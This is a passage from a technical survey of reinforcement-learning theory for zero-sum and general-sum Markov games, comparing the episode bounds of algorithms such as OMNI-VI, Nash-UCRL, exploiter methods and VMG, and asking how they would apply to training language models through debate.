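The transition probabilities form a matrix with a row for each combination of state and actions and a column for each next state. By definition, this matrix is the product of one with d columns and one with d rows, so d is at least its rank. In a debate, each combination of transcript and message leads to a different longer transcript, so every row contains a single 1, each in a different column, and the rank equals the number of rows. At the second turn of the debater who spoke first, there are about 10¹⁴¹⁰ such combinations, so d must be at least that large if the debate continues afterwards. The same problem arises in any game whose state is the full history. For d to be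 small, many different moves must lead to the same few distributions over next states, which is possible with text only if the state is some summary of the transcript.

### The OMNI-VI algorithm

Xie and colleagues call their algorithm OMNI-VI, for optimistic minimax value iteration. One learner controls both players for K episodes of H steps. (The paper calls this the offline setting, although it involves no fixed dataset.) Before each episode, the learner goes backwards from step H to step 1 and does the following at each step:

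1. It fits two linear functions to the data from all earlier episodes, using least squares with a small penalty on large weights. The targets for one function are the reward plus an upper estimate of the next state's value, and the targets for the other use a lower estimate.
2. It adds a bonus to the first function and subtracts the same bonus from the second. After cutting both off at −H and H, it has an upper bound Q̄(s, a, b) and a lower bound Q̲(s, a, b).
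3. In each state that it needs, it treats Q̄ and Q̲ as the payoff matrices of a game between the two players and computes a coarse correlated equilibrium σ of that game.
4. It averages Q̄ and Q̲ over σ to get the upper and lower estimates V̄(s) and V̲(s), which the regression at the previous step will use.

The learner then plays the episode, drawing both actions together from σ in each state.

The bonus is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the earlier data at that step, and β is about dH times a logarithmic factor. In the tabular case, this equals β/√(1 + n) for a combination of state and actions the learner has tried n times. With general features, the bonus can be small even in a state the learner has never seen if its features resemble those in the data, so the learner doesn't have to visit every state.

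### Why the algorithm needs a coarse correlated equilibrium

For the learner to explore enough, each player must use an optimistic estimate of its own payoff, so player one maximises Q̄ and player two minimises Q̲. These two matrices differ until the learner has enough data, which makes the game at each state general-sum (one player's gain need not equal the other's loss) even though the original game is zero-sum.

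The players cannot solve their own matrices separately. Suppose the entries of Q̄, which are player one's payoffs, are 0.5 and 0.5 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. Player one's safe choice is the top row. If player two solves Q̲ and chooses the left column, the selected entry of Q̄ is 0.5, but player one could get 1 by switching to the bottom row, so 0.5 is not a valid upper bound on what player one could gain against player two's strategy.

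A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over pairs of moves from which neither player gains by committing in advance to a different move. For these two matrices, the conditions are

E[Q̄(a, b)] ≥ E[Q̄(a′, b)] for every a′, and E[Q̲(a, b)] ≤ E[Q̲(a, b′)] for every b′,

where E averages over pairs (a, b) drawn from σ. The left side of the first condition is V̄(s). The right side depends on σ only through player two's own part of it, the marginal strategy ν. So V̄(s) is at least as large as anything player one could earn by replying to ν, judged by Q̄. Since Q̄ overestimates the true values against ν, V̄(s) is an upper bound on the payoff of a best response to ν. In the same way, V̲(s) is a lower bound on what player one's marginal strategy μ guarantees.

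The difference between V̄ and V̲ at the start of the game is therefore an upper bound on the exploitability of μ and ν, apart from a small rounding error. The learner can calculate this difference without knowing the equilibrium, and after K episodes it returns the μ and ν from the episode where the difference was smallest. The players need to coordinate their moves only during training, because the final strategies are independent.

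A Nash equilibrium of the general-sum game also satisfies both conditions, but computing one is intractable in general. Computing a coarse correlated equilibrium requires only a linear program, because the conditions are linear in the probabilities of σ.

### Small errors can change the equilibrium

Coarse correlated equilibria cause a problem for the proof because a tiny change in the payoffs can greatly change their value. Xie and colleagues give an example with two moves per player. In each cell of the table below, player one wants to maximize the first number and player two wants to minimize the second.

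| Moves | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 1.01, −1.01 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Top, right | 0.01, −1 | −0.01, −1 |
| Bottom, left | 1, −0.01 | 1, 0.01 |
| Bottom, right | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the first game, top always gives player one 0.01 more than bottom, and left always gives player two 0.01 more than right. The only coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore top left, where player one gets 1.01. The second game changes each payoff by at most 0.02, but this reverses both preferences, so the only coarse correlated equilibrium is bottom right, where player one gets 0.

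This matters because the regression targets include V̄, which the learner computed from the same past episodes. V̄ may depend on chance events in those episodes, so the noise in them may not average out. The usual remedy is to fix a finite grid of functions in advance, prove that the noise averages out for each one, and use the fact that the learner's function is close to one of them. Here Q̄ is close to a function on the grid, but the equilibrium value computed from Q̄ may be far from the one computed from that function.

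The solution is to round the parameters of Q̄ and Q̲ to the grid before computing the equilibrium. The learner can then produce only finitely many equilibria, and the proof can cover them all. Rounding does little harm because an equilibrium of the rounded game is still nearly an equilibrium of the original. If the players of the second game chose top left, for example, each could gain only 0.01 by switching. The learner rounds each coordinate separately, which takes about d² operations and doesn't require storing the grid. Xie and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could make rounding unnecessary.

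The value of a zero-sum matrix game never changes by more than the largest change in a payoff, so these games do not have this instability. A version of OMNI-VI that controls only player one, against an arbitrary opponent, solves a zero-sum game with the matrix Q̄, so it needs no rounding. Player one's goal is to earn almost as much as the equilibrium value. Xie and colleagues compare this setting to robust decision problems, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a set. In those problems the player knows the set but does not see the adversary's choice, while in this setting the learner sees the opponent's actions but must learn their effects.

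When players take turns, as in most of a debate, the equilibrium at each state is the best action for the player whose turn it is. Xie and colleagues still use rounding here. At player one's states, the learner evaluates Q̲ at the action that maximises Q̄, and this value can jump when the maximising action changes.

### From timesteps to episodes

Xie and colleagues scale each step's reward to lie between −1 and 1 and write T for the total number of timesteps, so T = KH. They bound the sum of the exploitabilities over all K episodes by about

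√(d³H³T),

up to logarithmic factors. The sum of the bonuses is the main term. At a single step of the game, the sum of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) over K episodes is at most about √(dK). In the tabular case, this is what happens when the learner visits each of d coordinates K/d times, because the sum of 1/√n over n visits grows like √n. Multiplying by H steps and by β, which is about dH, gives d^(3/2)H²√K, and substituting K = T/H gives the bound.

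Dividing by K gives an average exploitability of about √(d³H⁴/K), so the learner reaches exploitability ε after about

d³H⁴/ε²

episodes. The paper states the same result as d³H⁵/ε² timesteps. If one instead scales the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, ε shrinks by a factor of 2H, and the number of episodes becomes d³H²/(4ε²). With 1,000 features, six steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 9 × 10¹¹, before constants and logarithms.

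The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, but it is poor for small games without useful features. With 1,000 states and ten actions for each player, the tabular d is |S||A|² = 100,000, so d³ is 10¹⁵. The best tabular algorithms need a number of episodes proportional to d rather than d³, according to the comparison in *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games* (Chen, Zhou and Gu, 2021).

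Part of the excess comes from the proof, which uses a grid that has to cover all the entries of a d × d matrix. Xie and colleagues attribute an extra factor of √d in their bound to this requirement, and that factor becomes d in the number of episodes. Algorithms for general function classes reduce d³ to d².

### Mixtures of known models

Chen and colleagues study a different kind of linear structure, the linear mixture game, in which

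P(s′ | s, a, b) = θ_h·φ(s′ | s, a, b).

Here φ describes the whole transition, including the next state, and the learner knows it. It is as if the learner already had d simulators and the real game mixed their predictions in unknown proportions. The only unknowns at each step are the d numbers in θ_h, whereas a linear Markov game has d unknown numbers for every next state. Neither model is a special case of the other. Chen and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the rewards, which again lie between −1 and 1 at each step.

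For any function V, the expected value of V(s′) is the inner product of θ_h with the sum of φ(s′ | s, a, b)V(s′) over next states. The learner can in principle calculate that sum, so each observed value of V̄(s′) is a noisy measurement of θ_h. The Nash-UCRL algorithm estimates θ_h by regression, giving more weight to measurements whose estimated variance is low. It then adds bonuses and computes coarse correlated equilibria, much as OMNI-VI does.

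Nash-UCRL needs no rounding because its target for each old episode uses the V̄ computed before that episode, which cannot have adapted to the episode's chance events. OMNI-VI instead recalculates the targets for all its old data whenever V̄ changes. Chen and colleagues also say that Nash-UCRL saves memory, because OMNI-VI needs memory exponential in d to store its grid, but OMNI-VI can avoid storing the grid by rounding each coordinate separately.

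Nash-UCRL reaches exploitability ε after about

(d²H³ + dH⁴)/ε²

episodes. In terms of total exploitability over T timesteps, the bound is dH√T when d ≥ H and T ≥ d⁴H². Chen and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm some linear mixture game forces a total of at least a constant times dH√T, so their algorithm is optimal up to logarithms in this range. The hard game has only one active player. By a similar argument, they extend the lower bound to linear Markov games, which leaves OMNI-VI a factor of √(dH) above it.

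Debate fits this model much better than the linear Markov model. The learner already knows how transcripts grow, which a single known simulator describes exactly, so only the judge is unknown. One can treat the verdict as a final random transition to "win" or "lose". If the probability of each verdict is a linear function of d known features of the transcript, the debate is a linear mixture game. The number of episodes needed then depends on d and H, not on the number of possible transcripts.

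Nash-UCRL still requires an enormous computation. OMNI-VI can calculate Q̄ in any state directly from that state's features, but Nash-UCRL needs V̄ at the next states, which requires Q̄ there, and so on to the end of the game. In a debate, this means evaluating every possible continuation. Chen and colleagues show that their algorithm is efficient only for features of a special form, and only with a subroutine that calculates the sums over next states. So if a judge were linear in known features, a learner might need few verdicts to learn how the judge decides and still be unable to compute the best arguments.

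### Learning the features

Both models above assume that the learner is given the right features. A low-rank Markov game has the same transition formula as a linear Markov game, but the learner does not know φ. In *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games*, Ni, Song and colleagues (2022) give the learner a class Φ of candidate feature functions and a class Ψ of candidates for μ, and assume that these classes contain the true functions.

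In each round, the learner follows its latest policy up to step h, then picks a joint action uniformly at random and records the next state. It also collects a second sample in which the random actions start one step earlier. It then chooses the pair of functions from Φ and Ψ that gives the observed transitions the highest likelihood. Treating the chosen features as correct, it adds a bonus for unfamiliar directions and computes an equilibrium of the fitted model. At the end it returns the policy with the smallest estimated gap. The number of episodes needed is about

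H⁶d⁴A² log(|Φ||Ψ|)/ε²,

where A is the number of joint actions, which is the product of the two players' numbers of actions if they move simultaneously.

The powers of d and H are higher than in OMNI-VI's bound, and the bound includes the logarithm of the number of candidates. The dependence on A is more serious. A learner that knows the features can use data about one action to judge a similar one, but a learner that doesn't know them has to try all actions at random first. In a debate, A² is about 10⁹⁴⁰ if a message counts as one action. Even with tokens as actions (A = 50,000 and H = 600), the formula gives about 10⁴⁰ episodes for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring the logarithm. Learning the features also does not remove the low-rank condition, which the full transcript violates.

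Learned features are more promising when many observations show the same underlying situation, like photographs of one chessboard from different angles. Ni and colleagues call this a block Markov game. Each observation belongs to exactly one of Z hidden situations, and the transitions depend only on that situation, so d = Z·A regardless of the number of observations. For these games, they also give a version that searches for features that linearly predict a range of test functions of the next state, instead of modeling the next state itself. This is easier to do with neural networks, but the bound contains A³ instead of A². In their experiments, a neural-network implementation outperformed deep Q-learning combined with fictitious play, a standard method in which players respond to their opponents' past strategies.

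### Separate features for each player

In OMNI-VI, the features depend on both players' actions, so the tabular case has |S||A|² features instead of |S||A|. With m players, the number of joint actions is exponential in m. Cui, Zhang and Du (2023) note in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* that methods in which each player models only the value of its own actions often work surprisingly well in practice. They propose a theoretical model of this, with a separate feature function φᵢ(s, aᵢ) for each player i. Yuanhao Wang and others independently proposed a similar model the same year.

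*Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Cui and Du, 2024) uses a version that fixes the other players' policies and averages over their actions. The rewards and transitions that player i then faces must be linear in φᵢ. The weights may change with the other players' policies, but the features must stay the same. In the tabular case, d is only the number of states times the player's own number of actions. This helps most when players move simultaneously, as when two debaters choose their opening answers. When they take turns, the features in OMNI-VI already depend only on the action of the player to move.

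The assumption would be very restrictive if it had to hold for every policy of the other players. Suppose that player one's feature vector for some action in state s is the average of its vectors in two other states. By linearity, the transition probabilities in s are then the average of those in the other two states. If player two changes its behaviour only in s, that average stays the same, so player two's choice in s cannot affect the transitions. The same argument applies to any linear dependence between feature vectors from different states. At each step, the other player's action could then matter in at most d states, and features would be hardly better than a table. The three papers avoid this by requiring linearity only for policies that their algorithms might produce. Dai and colleagues' algorithm, for example, chooses its policy in a state based on that state's features, so it cannot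 freely change its behaviour in one state alone.

Learning with separate features is also harder because the other players keep changing their policies, so a player's old data reflect how its actions fared against policies that have since changed. Cui and colleagues therefore store old policies instead of old data, and in each round they use the stored policies to collect new data that reflect the other players' current behaviour. Since the learner controls every player, it can also hold the policies fixed for many episodes and estimate accurately what every action would have earned. But holding them fixed makes the number of episodes grow as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

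Wang and others obtained a bound that scales as 1/ε², but it also contains the fifth power of the number of actions. Their method improves the joint policy round by round, working backwards through the steps. At each state, it needs an upper bound on how much any player could still gain by deviating, and this upper bound must not depend on the random data. Proving such an upper bound for players who explore by following their current policies would solve an open problem about bandits with linear features. Wang and others instead had the players choose actions uniformly at random, which introduces the dependence on the number of actions.

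Dai and colleagues allow the upper bound to depend on the data, provided it is correct with high probability and small on average. The bound may occasionally be very large, so they repeat the calculation several times and, for each state, keep the run with the smallest bound. Each run has at least an even chance of giving a bound no more than twice the average, so the probability that ten runs all fail to do so is less than 1 in 1,000.

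Dai and colleagues also had to deal with actions that a player rarely chooses, whose estimated values can be far off. A bonus large enough to cover the worst error for every action would prevent the 1/ε² rate, so they give each action its own bonus, which is large only where the estimate may be very wrong. Because the player seldom chooses those actions, the average bonus under the player's own policy stays small.

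The table compares the number of episodes each method needs to find a coarse correlated equilibrium in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Each step's reward or loss lies between 0 and 1, A is the largest number of actions any player has, and the formulas omit logarithmic factors. The linearity assumptions differ somewhat between the papers.

| Method | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | m⁴d⁴H¹⁰/ε⁴ |
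| Wang and others (2023) | m²d⁴H⁶A⁵/ε² |
| Dai and colleagues | m⁴d⁵H⁶/ε² |

All three results cover games with many players and arbitrary payoffs, where computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. In a two-player zero-sum game, they also give an approximate Nash equilibrium. If neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from the joint distribution, adding the two conditions shows that the players' separate strategies have exploitability at most 2ε. With two players and 1,000 features, Dai and colleagues' bound is lower than Wang and colleagues' when a player has six or more actions. With H = 6 and ε = 0.1, it is about 130 times lower than Cui and colleagues'.

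The logarithms in Dai and colleagues' bound still include log |S|. With 10⁹⁴⁰ possible transcripts, this is about 2,200, which is substantial but tiny compared with |S|. They report that Fan and others obtained a smaller bound in 2024, m²d²H⁶/ε², by assuming that the learner can return to any state it has visited and try again from there. Many physical environments do not allow this, but a debate does, since two language models can resume from any saved transcript. Dai and colleagues leave it to future research to make either result completely independent of |S|.

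## General function classes and neural networks in Markov games

The bounds for linear games depend on d, the number of features. A general function class, such as the functions that a neural network of a given shape can compute, has no obvious d. The number of functions in the class is not enough on its own to replace it. For a lock with a million combinations, the class could contain one function per combination, equal to 1 for that combination and 0 for all others. The natural logarithm of the number of functions is only about 14, but a learner may have to try almost every combination. The theory therefore also needs a limit on how often a function that fits all the past data can be badly wrong about the next observation.

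### Counting surprises

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced such a measure in 2013, the eluder dimension. Take a class of functions on some set of points and an accuracy ε. A point x is ε-independent of earlier points x₁, …, xₙ if the class contains two functions f and f′ with

√( Σ (f(xᵢ) − f′(xᵢ))² ) ≤ ε  and  |f(x) − f′(x)| > ε.

The two functions nearly agree on all the points seen so far but disagree at x, so a learner who has settled on one of them can be wrong at x. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, every point is ε′-independent of the points before it.

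For example, let f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Two functions of this form that agree exactly at (1, 0) and (0, 1) agree everywhere, so at most two points can have values that earlier points don't determine. With d features the maximum is d, and allowing for small disagreements adds a logarithmic factor. The maximum for the lock is 999,999.

A small eluder dimension is sufficient for easy learning, but not necessary. Consider the functions on the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are 0 below some threshold and 1 from there upwards. A learner who sees the inputs 1, 2, 3, … in order can be surprised 999 times, because the functions with thresholds k and k + 1 agree on every number before k and disagree at k. But a learner who wants a high value can choose 1,000, and one who wants to know the threshold can find it with ten queries by binary search.

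The optimistic method mentioned earlier acts on the function that predicts the highest reward among those that fit the data. The eluder dimension limits how many times that prediction can fail, which leads to a bound for the method.

When rewards are noisy, one mismatched observation is not enough to rule out a function, so the learner has to keep every function whose excess squared error on the past data is below a tolerance β, which is about the logarithm of the number of functions. Over K rounds, the errors then add up to at most about √(dβK), where d is the eluder dimension. For example, in a table with d entries, the error remaining after n visits to an entry is about √(β/n). If the learner visits each entry K/d times, these errors add up to about 2√(dβK).

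### Surprises about Bellman errors

In a game with several steps, a candidate function f can be wrong about transitions as well as rewards. Its error is the Bellman residual f − T^μ f, the difference between f's prediction at one step and what that prediction should have been, given f's values at the next step and player one's policy μ. The Bellman eluder dimension counts surprises among these residuals. *The Power of Exploiter* adapts the single-player version by including the residuals for every policy μ that some function in the class implies.

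The definition also uses probability distributions in place of single points. A distribution is ε-independent of earlier ones if some residual's average under it exceeds ε in absolute value, while the squares of the same residual's averages under the earlier distributions sum to at most ε². The count can be taken over single combinations of a state and two actions, or over the distributions that the learner's own policies can produce. The Bellman eluder dimension takes the smaller count at each step, then the maximum over the H steps.

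A function's averages can be much less surprising than its values at individual points. Suppose the players see one of a million photographs, and a hidden coin decides which of two fixed distributions it comes from. Their earlier moves can change only the coin's bias. An arbitrary function of the photograph has a million separate values, but if heads has probability p, the function's average is p times its average over "heads" photographs plus (1 − p) times its average over "tails" photographs. These two averages determine the function's average under every policy, so there can be only about two surprises.

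### A main player and an exploiter

Jin, Liu and Yu give the two players different tasks. Player one, the main player, looks for a strategy that no opponent can beat. Player two, the exploiter, looks for weaknesses in whatever the main player is currently doing. The idea comes from AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level in the computer game StarCraft II. Before each episode, the learner goes through four steps:

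1. It keeps every function f in the class F that predicts its own targets, at each step of the game, nearly as well as the best function in G does. A target is the observed reward plus the minimax value that f assigns to the next state.
2. From these functions, it picks the one that gives the starting state the highest value, U. The main player adopts the policy μ that this function implies.
3. It repeats the selection with targets that assume player one uses μ and player two replies optimally. From the functions that pass, it picks the one that gives μ the lowest value, L. The exploiter adopts the best reply to μ according to that function.
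4. If U − L is below a set threshold, it stops and returns μ. Otherwise the players play one episode with these two policies, and the learner adds the result to its data.

With high probability, the equilibrium value function Q* passes the first selection, and the value function of μ against a best response passes the second. U is then at least the equilibrium value, and L is at most the value that μ guarantees, so U − L is an upper bound on player one's share of the exploitability.

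This difference is also at most the sum, over the H steps, of the two chosen functions' average errors in the next episode. If the difference is large, that episode is likely to reveal an error, and the Bellman eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. The argument depends on the exploiter because, if player two just played its own equilibrium strategy, the data might never include the situations that a best response would lead the main player into. Running the algorithm again with the roles swapped gives a strategy for player two.

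### Why earlier methods needed optimistic closure

OMNI-VI and the tabular algorithms before it treat the players symmetrically. They raise the estimate for each state and pair of actions separately, which amounts to using the function

f̄(s, a, b) = the largest value of f(s, a, b) among all functions f that fit the data.

Optimistic closure is the assumption that f̄ belongs to the function class. It holds for tables, whose entries can change independently, and for some linear games. In general, though, f̄ takes its values from different functions at different inputs and does not equal any one of them everywhere.

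Jin, Liu and Yu illustrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Suppose seven payoff matrices fit the data: the true matrix, three that each raise one of player one's wins to 1.1, and three that each raise one of player two's wins to 1.1. A symmetric method needs each player to choose the strategy and matrix that together give the highest payoff against the other's strategy. No such pair of choices exists. Each matrix raises at most one of player one's wins, so mixing moves gives up part of the extra 0.1, and player one does best to play a single move and assume the matrix that raises its payoff. The same is true for player two. But two fixed moves in rock-paper-scissors are never best replies to each other. If the class also contained the matrix in which all three of player one's wins are worth 1.1, and the corresponding one for player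 two, a solution would exist in which both players mix evenly.

The exploiter algorithm avoids this problem because it picks a single matrix from the class by its equilibrium value. It might pick the one in which player one gets 1.1 for beating scissors with rock. That game is worth 1/93 to player one, whose equilibrium strategy plays rock, scissors and paper with probabilities 30/93, 31/93 and 32/93. The exploiter's most promising reply is to play scissors and assume that beating paper with scissors earns it 1.1, which would leave player one with −5.2/93. The difference, U − L, is 6.2/93, or about 0.07. When the exploiter plays scissors, the result tests one of the two assumptions that produced this difference if player one plays rock or paper.

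### The general bound and the linear case

Each of the H steps contributes errors of at most about √(dβK) over K episodes, so the average difference U − L is at most about H√(dβ/K). Setting this equal to ε gives the bound already quoted from *The Power of Exploiter*,

H²d log(|F||G|)/ε²

episodes, where the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and d is the Bellman eluder dimension at accuracy ε/H.

With linear features and a complete class, the Bellman eluder dimension and the logarithm of the number of functions on a fine grid at each step are both about the number of features. The bound becomes H²d²/ε², where d is now the number of features. With 1,000 features, six steps and ε = 0.1, this gives 3.6 × 10⁹ episodes for one player's strategy. OMNI-VI needs about H²d³/ε² on the same scale. The two bounds omit different constants, so the meaningful improvement is the factor of d.

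According to Xiong and colleagues, this improvement arises because the exploiter algorithm is optimistic only about the value of the starting state. OMNI-VI instead adds a bonus at every step, which is why its proof needs such a large grid.

OMNI-VI runs efficiently, but the exploiter algorithm does not, because it has to find the most optimistic function that fits the data. This is the same intractable search as in the single-player case. Xiong and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the d² bound.

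### Other opponents and other ways to explore

A learner that controls only player one cannot make its opponent act as an exploiter. *Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for this setting that resembles the main player's half of the exploiter method. Its minimax eluder dimension counts surprises only among residuals of the Nash Bellman operator, and only at individual combinations of a state and both players' actions, because the learner cannot control which distributions the opponent produces. If candidate values lie between 0 and 1, player one earns on average within ε of the equilibrium value after about H²d log N/ε² episodes, where d is the minimax eluder dimension and N is the number of functions on a fine grid.

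A player can earn more than the equilibrium value against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors that value is 0, but playing paper wins every time against an opponent who always plays rock. Zhan and colleagues therefore compare the player with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Because of an earlier hardness result, they assume that the player learns which policy the opponent used in each past episode. Their algorithm DORIS keeps a probability distribution over the player's policies. After each episode, it estimates how well each policy does against the one just revealed, with an optimistic adjustment, and shifts probability towards the policies with higher estimates.

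DORIS's regret grows as √K over K episodes. If all players use it, the mixture of their policies approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which in a two-player zero-sum game also yields an approximate Nash equilibrium. DORIS requires opponents to reveal their policies, which is easy when one learner trains both players, but an independent opponent may have no reason to do so. It also keeps a probability for every policy in its class, which is impractical when the class is large.

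Huang and colleagues give an algorithm for a learner that controls both players and chooses policies from a separate class. It finds the best strategies within that class, provided that the function class can represent the value of each policy against its best response, and the corresponding backups. In another version, the candidates are full models of the game. This version does not need completeness, because a model can calculate the backup of any function, but the true model must be among the candidates, and the learner needs a set of test functions that detect any error that would affect the values.

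With rewards between −1 and 1 at each step, the number of episodes for the model-based version grows as H³W²A/ε², where A is the number of actions and W is the witness rank. The witness rank is roughly the rank of a table of each model's prediction error on the games produced by each pair of policies. The factor A makes the bound useless if a whole message counts as one action.

Xiong and colleagues draw a function at random instead of searching for the most optimistic one, a method called posterior sampling. A function's probability falls exponentially with its excess error on the data and rises exponentially with the value it predicts at the start. A second player, called the booster, draws its function in a similar way but favours low values for the main player's policy. In experiments on simpler problems, sampling often beats choosing the most optimistic function, which can be far too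 optimistic about typical cases.

For linear Markov games with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, player one's total shortfall over T episodes is about H²d√T. Reaching an average shortfall of ε therefore takes about H⁴d²/ε² episodes, or H²d²/ε² if the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the same as for the exploiter algorithm. The guarantee holds only in expectation, while the exploiter algorithm's holds with high probability. Sampling from the required distribution may also be intractable. *Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL* (Qiu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to models of the game and to adversarial opponents.

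### The decision-estimation coefficient

Eluder dimensions give only upper bounds, which can be far too pessimistic, as in the threshold example. Foster, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making*, study a quantity that gives lower bounds as well. Their learner has a class 𝓜 of candidate models, chooses the policies of all players, and returns a joint policy after T episodes. Let h_M(π) be the total amount that the players could gain by deviating from the joint policy π if M is the true model. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the exploitability. For a scale ε and a reference model M̄, the multi-agent decision-estimation coefficient is

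dec_ε(𝓜, M̄) = min over p, q of max over M in 𝓜 of E_{π∼p}[h_M(π)],

where M must satisfy E_{π∼q}[D²(M(π), M̄(π))] ≤ ε².

Here M(π) is the distribution of everything the learner would observe, including the rewards, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over outcomes of (√P − √Q)². For two coins that land heads with probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 + δ, D² is about δ².

The learner chooses a distribution q over policies for exploration and a distribution p for its final answer. An adversary then picks the model in which that answer is most exploitable, among those that exploration would hardly distinguish from M̄. The coefficient of the whole class, dec_ε(𝓜), is the largest value over all mixtures M̄ of models in the class.

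Suppose a lock has N combinations, one of which gives reward 1 with probability 1/2 + δ, while the others give it with probability 1/2. If q is uniform over the combinations, the average distance from a lock with no special combination is about δ²/N. The adversary can then raise δ to about ε√N, and since the learner does not know which combination is special, the coefficient is also about ε√N. In T episodes a learner can detect distances down to a scale of about ε = 1/√T, so its error is about √(N/T). Reaching an error of α therefore takes about N/α² episodes, as in the tabular case.

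Foster and colleagues prove that some algorithm achieves an exploitability of about dec_ε(𝓜) with ε = √(log|𝓜|/T). They also prove that for some model in the class, no algorithm can do better than about dec_ε(𝓜) at a smaller scale, where dec_ε(𝓜) is about ε²T when the number of players is fixed. For finding a coarse correlated equilibrium of a matrix game with A and B actions, dec_ε(𝓜) is about ε√(A + B). A refined version of the upper bound gives (A + B)/ε² rounds, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors, but the lower bound gives only (A + B)/ε, which is 100 times smaller at ε = 0.01.

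In general, part of the gap between the upper and lower bounds comes from log|𝓜|, which reflects the difficulty of estimating the model. No general bound can drop this term completely, even for one player, but the difference in scales appears only with several players. Ignoring logarithms and constants, this difference can mean that the lower bound rules out an exploitability below 0.01 while the upper bound guarantees only 0.1.

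Foster and colleagues prove that no complexity measure in a very broad family can close this gap. They construct two classes of two-player zero-sum games and pair each game in one class with a game in the other. Paired games have the same expected rewards for every pair of policies, and the distances between models are the same in both classes. Yet about 1/ε episodes are enough to learn an equilibrium in one class, while the other needs about 1/ε². So no quantity calculated only from expected rewards and pairwise distances can give the right number of episodes for both classes.

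The extra difficulty comes from what the learner cannot observe. A single player who tries a policy sees how much it earns, but two players who try a pair of strategies see only their payoffs, not how much either could have gained by deviating. Foster and colleagues show that learning an equilibrium is in this sense equivalent to a single-player problem in which the learner never sees its own reward.

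### Neural networks

In the exploiter algorithm's bound, both log|F| and the Bellman eluder dimension can be very large for a neural network. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so log|F| may be as large as 1.1 × 10¹⁰. Even if the Bellman eluder dimension were 1, the bound would be about 4 × 10¹³ episodes for six steps and ε = 0.1.

The eluder dimension itself can be exponential in the number of inputs, even for a single unit. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, w·x − b) for an input x, weights w and a threshold b. Suppose v₁, …, vₘ are unit vectors such that any two have an inner product below 1/2. As with the nearly perpendicular vectors in the lower bound for a linear Q*, m can be exponentially large in the dimension d, here about e^(d/16), or about 10²⁷ for d = 1,000. The unit with w = vₖ and b = 1/2 outputs 1/2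 at vₖ and 0 at all the other vectors, so a learner can't distinguish it from a unit that always outputs 0 until it reaches vₖ. The outputs at earlier vectors therefore may not determine the output at the next one, however many the learner has seen, and the eluder dimension is at least m.

In this case the measure is not too pessimistic. If the vectors are actions and an unknown unit of this kind determines the reward, every wrong action earns 0, so trying one rules out only that action, as in a combination lock. If the reward were w·x instead, 1,000 well-chosen actions would reveal w up to noise.

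Xiong and colleagues consider residuals of the form σ(φ·θ), where σ is an increasing function with a slope between c₁ and c₂. Their complexity measure is then (c₂/c₁)² times its value in the linear case. A smoothed "leaky" ReLU, with a slope of 0.01 instead of 0 below the threshold, would give a factor of 10,000, which is large but not exponential. The ordinary ReLU is flat below the threshold, so c₁ is 0 and the bound is infinite.

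Bounds do survive for kernel methods, which are linear in a fixed and possibly infinite list of features. Very wide networks whose weights barely move during training behave approximately like this. In place of the number of features, *The Power of Exploiter* uses the effective dimension, the smallest n such that

(1/n) log det(I + (1/ε²) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ) ≤ 1/e

for any n feature vectors z₁, …, zₙ that the players' policies can produce on average. This is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary by more than ε. If the variation halves from each direction to the next, only about ten directions matter at ε = 0.001. If it shrinks as 1/j in the j-th direction, about 1,000 do. The class must still be complete, and because the features are fixed, these results do not cover networks that learn useful features during training.

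A bound can also hold for an arbitrary network if the game is simple. *The Power of Exploiter* shows that if all states fall into m hidden situations, a version of the Bellman eluder dimension that averages over actions is at most about m for any function class. The photograph example is the case m = 2. The bound still grows with log|F|, and the learner has to try actions at random, which multiplies the number of episodes by the number of joint actions. This approach again fails for full debate transcripts, because every transcript is its own situation.

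The bounds above again cover the worst case, and they do not explain why neural networks have done so well in games like Go and StarCraft. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that this success remained largely unexplained.

### Exploration without bonuses

Bonuses and sets of plausible functions are hard to construct for neural networks. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, avoid both by changing how the learner fits its model. For a matrix game, their algorithm, VMG, starts each round by computing an equilibrium (μ, ν) of its current estimate of the payoff matrix. It then looks for a new matrix A that minimises

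Σ (predicted payoff − observed payoff)² − α [ max over μ′ of A(μ′, ν) − min over ν′ of A(μ, ν′) ].

The sum runs over the past data, and the bracket is the exploitability of the current strategies according to A. VMG therefore selects models that fit the data and in which the current strategies are exploitable. It computes each player's best response in the new model and plays two rounds, one with player one's best response against ν and one with μ against player two's best response. If the strategies really are exploitable, they will change; otherwise the new data contradict the model. The learner is still optimistic, to a degree controlled by a single number α.

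With d linear features and bounded payoffs, VMG needs about d²/ε² observations in a matrix game. For Markov games, Yang and colleagues use the linear mixture model, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. With N players and H steps per episode, about Nd²H³/ε² episodes are enough to bring the average gain from deviating below ε. For two players, this matches the leading term of Nash-UCRL's bound for the same kind of game. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the bound becomes about d²H/ε², or 6 × 10⁸ episodes for 1,000 features, six steps and ε = 0.1. The bound also omits the logarithm of the number of states.

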